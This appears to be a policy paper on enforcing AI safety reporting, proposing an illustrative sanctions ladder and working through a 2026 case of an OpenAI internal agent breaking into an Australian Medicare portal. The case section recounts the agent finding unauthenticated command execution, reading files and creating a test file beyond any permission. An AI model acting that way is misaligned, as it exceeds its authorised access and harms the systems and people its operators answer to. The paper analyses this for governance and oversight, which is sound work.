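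Eisenbraun worried that reports would fall in number or change in character. In the long run, people kept reporting despite the narrower protection. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a later paper on the programme, puts the number of reports at about 32,000 a year, though air traffic also grew. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* still gives people ten days to file.

A safe harbour for AI companies would need tighter limits than the aviation programme has. That programme protects individuals, whose mistakes are mostly accidental, whereas a company decides how much to spend on safety and has a financial incentive to spend less. The safe harbour should therefore exclude any company that knew about a hazard and did nothing about it, or that keeps reporting the same failure. It should also leave victims free to sue.

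Copying the aviation model does not guarantee success. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would suit AI developers, who compete more fiercely over information and have almost no unions to encourage staff to take part. A compulsory system like Denmark's would stop companies from staying out, but officials would still have to notice when a company omitted information.

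### What enforcement costs

The most worrying drawback is that companies may test less, because a developer that has to report every dangerous result can avoid having any to report by not looking for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that can choose whether to investigate their products' risks. In the model, mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what companies already know, but companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. This effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society.

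The result depends on who pays for harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find that the result also holds when companies are liable only for negligence. If companies have to pay for all the harm they cause, the two disclosure rules work equally well. Customers who expect full compensation do not mind the risk, so a company gains nothing by hiding it. This may not apply to AI, because the damage could exceed what a developer can pay.

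Shavell (1994), using a different model in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds instead that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. Both results are theoretical, and neither measures how much testing AI developers would give up. A government can limit the problem by requiring the tests as well as the reports, as the EU does for the most advanced models. California's duty to summarise internal assessments is weaker here, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise.

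Companies may also keep fewer records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms do this deliberately when they fear that lawyers will use the records in court. Incident reports would then be less useful, and the company itself would know less about what went wrong.

Heavy penalties for failing to report can produce too many reports, because a cautious lawyer will send anything that might count as an incident. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. Reports of near misses are still valuable, but someone has to read them. NASA analysts wanted to telephone about 16 percent of the people who filed, which meant almost 900 calls a year for 5,500 reports.

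Duplicate reporting duties waste staff time at both companies and agencies. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that disclosure need not cost developers much, because they already produce much of the information for their own use. Governments can reduce the cost further by removing duplicate requests. The report's argument is convincing for existing test results, but less so for an incident that a company has to investigate from scratch within 72 hours.

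Every report also creates another copy of sensitive information. A description of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same, and rivals could learn from test results what a company is working on. Bommasani and colleagues think developers can give the government commercial secrets at little risk if the government keeps them secure. That is harder when several states and a federal department all receive the same report. A serious leak could also discourage later reports, as publication did in Denmark.

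Harm to users depends mostly on the choice of sanction, since fines and public notices leave the product available and a suspension does not.

A developer might also avoid strict rules by releasing new models late in a market, or not at all. This is more likely than relocating, because moving its headquarters would achieve little under a law that applies to any model sold there. The older cases are little help in estimating how often this would happen, because a nursing home cannot move its residents abroad to avoid a weekly fine and a nuclear reactor cannot be relocated.

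## A ladder for frontier developers, worked through

The ladder in this section is an illustration based on the earlier cases. No government has adopted it, and its deadlines and rates are invented. It assumes a single authority that receives developers' reports and can apply most of the sanctions itself, roughly as the European Commission can.

### What developers would have to file

A developer would register each major safety evaluation before running it. It would submit the results and methods before releasing a model, then every three months for as long as anyone used the model, including the developer's own staff. The authority would know from the register which filings were due, so it could spot a missing one the day after the deadline.

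Incident reporting is harder to enforce, because only the developer may know that anything has happened. The developer would have 72 hours to report once any of its safety or security staff had good reason to believe that a model had caused serious harm or entered someone else's computer system without permission. Every quarter, a senior executive would also sign a statement listing the company's incidents or declaring that there were none. A declaration of no incidents would work like a zero in ICCAT's catch form, and could likewise be false.

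The definition of an incident also has to cover small events that add up. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California's law with the EU AI Act that found gaps in incident reporting, including no way to combine related incidents that are individually too minor to report and no duty to report near misses. The illustrative duty would count related incidents together. Near misses would go into the quarterly statement, because there may be too many to report urgently. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents acting against real systems or people without permission in ten evaluation runs.

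### From a private notice to exclusion

In the table below, day 1 is the day the authority sends its first notice. For evaluation data, that is the day after the missed deadline. For incidents, it is the day the authority has a credible sign that something happened and asks about it. The developer can stop the process at any point by supplying the information, so its deadline at each rung is the day the next rung becomes available.

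| Rung | Missing evaluation data | Unanswered incident request | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Day 1, with 14 days to file | Day 1, with 72 hours to answer | Automatic |
| Public listing | Day 15 | Day 4 | Automatic |
| Daily charge | Day 15, counted from day 1 | Day 4, counted from day 1 | Automatic |
| Independent evaluator | Day 36 | Day 11 | Head of the authority |
| Loss of benefits | Day 60 | Day 30 | The agencies that grant them |
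| Hold on new releases | Day 90 | Day 45 | Head of the authority |
| Limits on one capability | Day 120 | Day 60 | Head of the authority |
| Exclusion | No fixed day | No fixed day | A court |

Officials can decline to impose a sanction at the independent evaluator rung or above, but they have to publish their reasons. The developer can appeal against any sanction. The authority can also skip a rung that would not hurt a particular company, an option the IMF did not have with Argentina.

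The costs and the existing legal powers vary a good deal:

| Rung | Cost to the developer | Way back | Does existing law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Staff time | File the report | Yes in the EU, through information requests |
| Public listing | Worried customers and investors | The authority marks the case as resolved | Probably needs a new power |
| Daily charge | 1 to 5 percent of daily turnover | Stops on filing | New York and Illinois from 2027, but only up to $1,000 a day |
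| Independent evaluator | Fees, and access to records and models | The evaluator confirms that nothing is missing | The EU can send experts, but billing the developer probably needs a new power |
| Loss of benefits | Government contracts and some shared information | Agencies restore them within a week | Depends on contracts and procurement law |
| Hold on new releases | Delayed income | Ends within two working days of a complete filing | In the EU if there is urgent danger; otherwise needs a new power |
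| Limits on one capability | Customers who need that capability | Ends on filing, with a later check | The EU can request restrictions and fine a provider that refuses |
| Exclusion | All sales in that market | Complete filing and an outside review | The EU can request a model's withdrawal, but excluding a company needs a new power |

California can sue for a one-off fine but has none of these intermediate steps.

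The daily charge starts at 1 percent of the developer's average daily turnover and rises by one percentage point each week to a maximum of 5 percent:

charge per day in week w = min(w, 5) percent × annual turnover ÷ 365

An invented developer with annual turnover of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, would pay $1 million a day in the first week, with the daily rate rising by $1 million each week until it reached $5 million in the fifth and stayed there. If the developer filed its evaluation data on day 10, it would owe nothing the first time, because it would still be within its notice period. If it filed on day 20, it would owe $39 million for all 20 days. A company with little revenue but billions from investors would pay a charge based on its annual AI spending instead, so it could not ignore the charge.

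Appointing an evaluator is probably the most useful rung because it produces the missing information. The authority would choose the evaluator, so that evaluators aren't rewarded for being lenient. A developer that files a false report would go straight to this rung, with no cure period. The difficulty is finding enough people who can do the work. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that when Australia announced plans for independent testing, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where those people were in the plan.

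Withdrawing benefits also requires care, because a developer that no longer hears about new threats may become easier to attack, and its customers could suffer. Agencies should therefore cut off new government contracts first and keep sending urgent warnings. Other companies could limit how much they share with a developer that contributes nothing, if antitrust law allows it.

A hold on releases comes before limits on a capability because it lets existing customers keep the products they use. The capability limit is modeled on ICCAT's ban on keeping a single species. If a developer withheld its tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, it would have to block detailed help with laboratory biology but could keep selling the model for everything else. For a company about to launch its main product, the hold could cost far more than the limit, so the authority should be able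 to swap their order.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

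The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

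The break-in happened around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* gives 18 June, which was still the date in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after learning of it.

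Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by this delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But no Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report at all. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged at a parliamentary hearing in October that notifying the authorities was at their discretion. Australia's 72-hour reporting rule for ransom payments, described by the consultancy Protiviti (2026), applies to organisations that pay hackers, so it did not cover a company whose own agent had done the hacking.

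Foreign laws probably did not fill the gap. California's definition of an incident mostly requires injury or death, and nobody was hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, but it is doubtful whether this breach was serious enough and whether the AI Act covers an internal agent. Even if a report was required, it would have gone to EU regulators rather than the Australian government.

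It is less clear whether the break-in itself was legal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### What the ladder would have changed

Suppose this ladder and the 72-hour duty had already applied in Australia. If OpenAI first learned of the break-in on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August. The email on 10 September would have been 26 days late.

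None of the rungs would have applied during those 26 days, because the authority would not have known that anything was missing, and Services Australia had not detected the break-in. The duty would have worked only if OpenAI had expected a penalty for hiding the incident. The ladder therefore needs a separate penalty for late reporting. The maximum here is one day's turnover, or half that for a company that reports before anyone asks. OpenAI would have qualified for the lower maximum.

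If an employee had tipped off the authority on 16 August, it could have sent OpenAI a private notice that day. If OpenAI had still stayed silent, the authority would have put it on the public list on 19 August and brought in an evaluator on 26 August, more than two weeks before the email.

Without a tip-off, the authority would have sent its first notice on 10 September, asking for anything the email left out. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so the case would probably have ended there. The table shows what would have followed in a hypothetical case where OpenAI instead refused to answer any more questions.

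| Rung | Date in 2026 | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | 10 September | Asked which systems the agent had entered and whether it was still running |
| Public listing | 13 September | Named OpenAI as refusing to answer, about ten days before Albanese announced the breach |
| Daily charge | 13 September | Begun at 1 percent of daily turnover, counted from 10 September |
| Independent evaluator | 20 September | Examined the agent's logs |
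| Loss of benefits | 9 October | Stopped new government contracts with OpenAI |
| Hold on new releases | 24 October | Kept new OpenAI models off the Australian market |
| Limits on one capability | 8 November | Stopped OpenAI from offering Australians agents that act on other people's websites |
| Exclusion | No fixed date | Required a court to find that everything else had failed |

Exclusion would have been hard to justify. Albanese himself called the direct consequences minor, and OpenAI's Australian customers had done nothing wrong.

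The larger delay, up to 54 of the 83 days, came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, so no penalty for withholding information could have shortened it. A requirement to check the logs of internet-connected agents within a week, for example, might have brought the report forward by more than the 72-hour rule would have. This would be expensive for companies that run billions of tests, but they could search the logs automatically for attempts to get past a login page and have staff read only the suspicious cases.

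The government lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after it arrived. A strict deadline for companies achieves little if nobody reads the report promptly, so the authority would need a contact point staffed at all hours.

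Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and heard nothing about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had. The illustrative deadline therefore starts when safety or security staff learn of an incident. If it started only when the chief executive learned of one, a company could gain time by not telling the chief executive.

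### Australia's plans

On 10 November Albanese published 18 recommendations from a government review of the incident and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the main ones. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". It also recommended exploring protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how Australian agencies can use what companies tell them about cyberattacks.

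The review also asked officials to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Albanese announced a new AI regulator with power to penalise companies that do not notify the government quickly or do not allow independent checks.

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

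The proposed offence could discourage companies from reporting incidents, because a company that reports one might expose itself to prosecution for failing to prevent it. The protections for disclosure could solve this, but only if they limit how prosecutors can use a company's own report. Prosecutors could still build a case from other evidence, as the FAA could against reckless pilots.

### Models that nobody can recall

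Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. After release, a recall or a limit on one capability would apply only to the developer's own service, because others would still have copies and could remove the safeguards.

Missing evaluation data matter somewhat less for open-weight models, since an independent evaluator can download the weights and start testing on the day of release. The developer may still know things that outsiders would take months to find, such as what the model learned during training. Incident reports are harder to get, because the developer usually cannot see what people do with their copies. Companies that host the model for others would have to report too.

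The public listing, the daily charge and a hold on the developer's next model would all still work after release. But the best time to act is before the first release, when a hold can still keep a dangerous model from spreading. Developers should therefore have to provide complete evaluation data before they release an open-weight model. This requirement would slow small developers and university groups, so it should apply only to models above a high capability threshold.

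### Models that stay inside the company

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not a product, so a hold on releases or a ban on sales would not have affected it. The listing, the charge and the evaluator do not depend on sales. For the higher rungs, an authority would need the power to restrict how a company uses its own model, for example by cutting the model off from the internet or barring it from unsupervised research.

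Only the country that hosts the developer or its computers can enforce such a restriction directly. For the Medicare agent, that probably meant the United States. Australia could have threatened to restrict OpenAI's sales in Australia instead, but that would have meant punishing one part of the business to influence another.

These restrictions should not discourage safety testing, so the authority should exempt well-isolated tests and restrict only the use that the missing information concerns.

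### Developers abroad

Most governments are in Australia's position. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, where each government has to deal with models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

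The EU AI Act shows one way around this. It applies to any company that puts models on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). A smaller market has less leverage, but it needs less to require reports than to require changes to a model. A developer that already files reports with the EU can easily send Australia a copy, so it is unlikely to leave the Australian market over a reporting duty, though it might leave over a duty to retrain its models.

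Australia has other leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main customers of large data centres awaiting government clearance there. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggests that the incident may influence those decisions. Delaying clearance could be a powerful sanction, but it would mostly hurt the firms building the centres. It would also tempt officials to overlook a missing safety report in order to secure an investment. A published rule barring developers with overdue reports from signing new agreements would be better than case-by-case threats.

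Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries like these should concentrate on how people use AI, because enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Australia's other technology laws have already angered the Trump administration. Starting with notices and listings reduces the political risk, since neither costs an American company money. But governing use would not have covered the Medicare incident, where OpenAI was the only user.

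Governments could share the work by accepting each other's filings and publishing a common list of overdue reports, but many are not ready. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

None of these sanctions can be enforced against a developer with no customers, staff or property in the country its agent attacks. That country's government can then only ask the developer's own government for help, or use its criminal law if an executive visits.

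### Agents with several owners

OpenAI built and ran the agent in the Medicare case, so it was obvious who should have reported. But often one company supplies the model, a second builds an agent on it, and a third uses the agent with its own passwords and data. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on disclosure by the provider work poorly when responsibility is divided this way. The developer may have no record of the harm, and the customer may not realise that the model caused it.

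The simplest answer is to require each company to report what it knows and to let companies meet this requirement with a joint report. This would produce duplicates, but the authority could combine them using a shared incident number, and duplicates are better than each company assuming that another has reported. The ladder should apply only to a company that had the information or deliberately avoided looking for it.

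### A company that can afford the charge

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks AI companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" (*Guardian*, cited in Bot Mutiny). He wants their leaders to face criminal liability.

He would be right about the invented developer with turnover of $100 million a day if the missing test results would force it to withdraw a model that earns it $20 million a day after costs. The charge reaches its maximum of $5 million a day in week five, so the company would still gain $15 million a day by paying it and keeping quiet. Only a charge of more than 20 percent of turnover would remove that gain, and officials would be reluctant to impose one that could bankrupt a less profitable company.

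This is why the ladder goes beyond financial penalties. The company can't pay to keep the evaluator out, and it can't hide the results once the evaluator has seen them. If it refuses access, the capability limit takes away the income that made concealment worthwhile.

Personal liability would help at the same point. An executive who signs a false statement that there were no incidents commits a simple, provable act, whereas deciding who is to blame for an AI agent's behaviour could take years. But if honest mistakes could lead to criminal charges, staff would consult lawyers before telling anyone about a problem. The offence should therefore cover only people who knew that a statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

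### When to skip rungs

The ladder should require developers to warn an affected organisation immediately, before they finish the report for the authority, because some dangers cannot wait for day 60. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. At that speed, even 72 hours is too long to leave a vulnerable organisation without a warning. OpenAI knew for at least 29 days that a government server would carry out instructions from strangers, and an attacker could have found the same flaw.

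The authority should also be able to go straight to a hold or a capability limit if it has evidence of serious and imminent harm. A missing report would not be enough by itself, because every late filing could then be treated as an emergency, but a refusal to answer can add to other evidence. For example, if a hospital's logs show that an agent is inside its network and the developer will not say whether it has stopped the agent, the authority has good grounds to order the developer to shut the agent down.

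Such an order should expire after, say, 14 days unless a court renews it. It should cover as little as possible, to avoid a repeat of June, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Once the immediate danger has passed, the company should face the sanction that the ordinary ladder sets for the missing report.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different kind of conditional access. An international AI organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting common oversight standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them AI inputs such as specialised chips. The proposal is modelled on international aviation and shipping bodies and on the Financial Action Task Force,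 which sets rules against money laundering.

Certification would deal with developers abroad better than the illustrative ladder does. A government that wanted its companies to keep selling overseas would have to supervise them at home, including the models they use only internally. A duty to report incidents could be one condition of certification. The certifying organisation would judge whether each country's regulator was doing its job, so it would not need to test every model itself.

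But, as with a CITES suspension, a careful developer would lose its export market because its government had not compelled a rival developer to report. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a factory had used an uncertified AI model to design a product.

The small number of important countries is a harder problem. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so serious enforcement might mean cutting off one of the world's two largest economies. That threat would be as hard to carry out as expulsion from a small industry body. Schwab and colleagues cite Leicht's argument that international rules cannot bind a US government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and a Chatham House study's forecast that meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

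Intermediate steps would make certification more credible. A country whose regulator had stopped sharing incident reports could first lose its vote in the organisation, then face extra checks on its exports of one kind of AI product, and lose its certificate only if those steps failed. IOSCO's experience suggests that posts and votes can influence regulators, but they are less likely to influence a president who objects to the organisation itself.

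### Objections from industry and from supporters of licensing

OpenAI and Anthropic have not opposed reporting duties in Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions. He said OpenAI had been trying to work out what standard to apply when it learned of the breaches. A clear rule would have saved it that work and would also bind its competitors. However, companies would be most likely to fight a daily charge or a hold on releases, which are much harder to accept than a duty to disclose.

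Some of the companies' objections would be fair. Reports contain commercial secrets, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned that legal duties can discourage companies from sharing information with each other. An automatic public listing could also damage a company that had filed on time if the authority lost its report. The private notice lets the company correct such an error before anyone else hears of it. Three days may be too short to do so for an incident request, so a dated receipt from the authority should be enough to stop the listing.

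Supporters of licensing would object that the ladder by default lets a developer sell its model until the authority has worked through weeks of notices and charges, and by then millions of people may depend on it. Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before releasing a model, so withholding test results would only delay its own launch. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, takes a similar position. She told The Straits Times that companies wanting to operate in Australia should follow its rules and regularly report on their evaluations, including how agents carry out tasks and not just whether they succeed.

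This argument is strong for evaluation data, because the results should exist before release and refusing permission hurts no existing customers. A licence is much less useful for incidents, which mostly happen after the authority has granted it. Revoking the licence would again be a sanction too drastic to use, so the authority would still need smaller ones. Licensing could also leave a small office deciding when every new model reaches the public, under pressure from companies losing money each day and from governments that want their own industry to win.

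A mixed system would avoid some of this by letting developers release a model once they had filed complete test results, without waiting for the authority to approve them. The ladder would apply to everything they had to report afterwards. The authority would still have to judge whether the results were complete, and a developer could leave out a damaging test that it had never registered. Employees and outside evaluators would be most likely to notice the omission.
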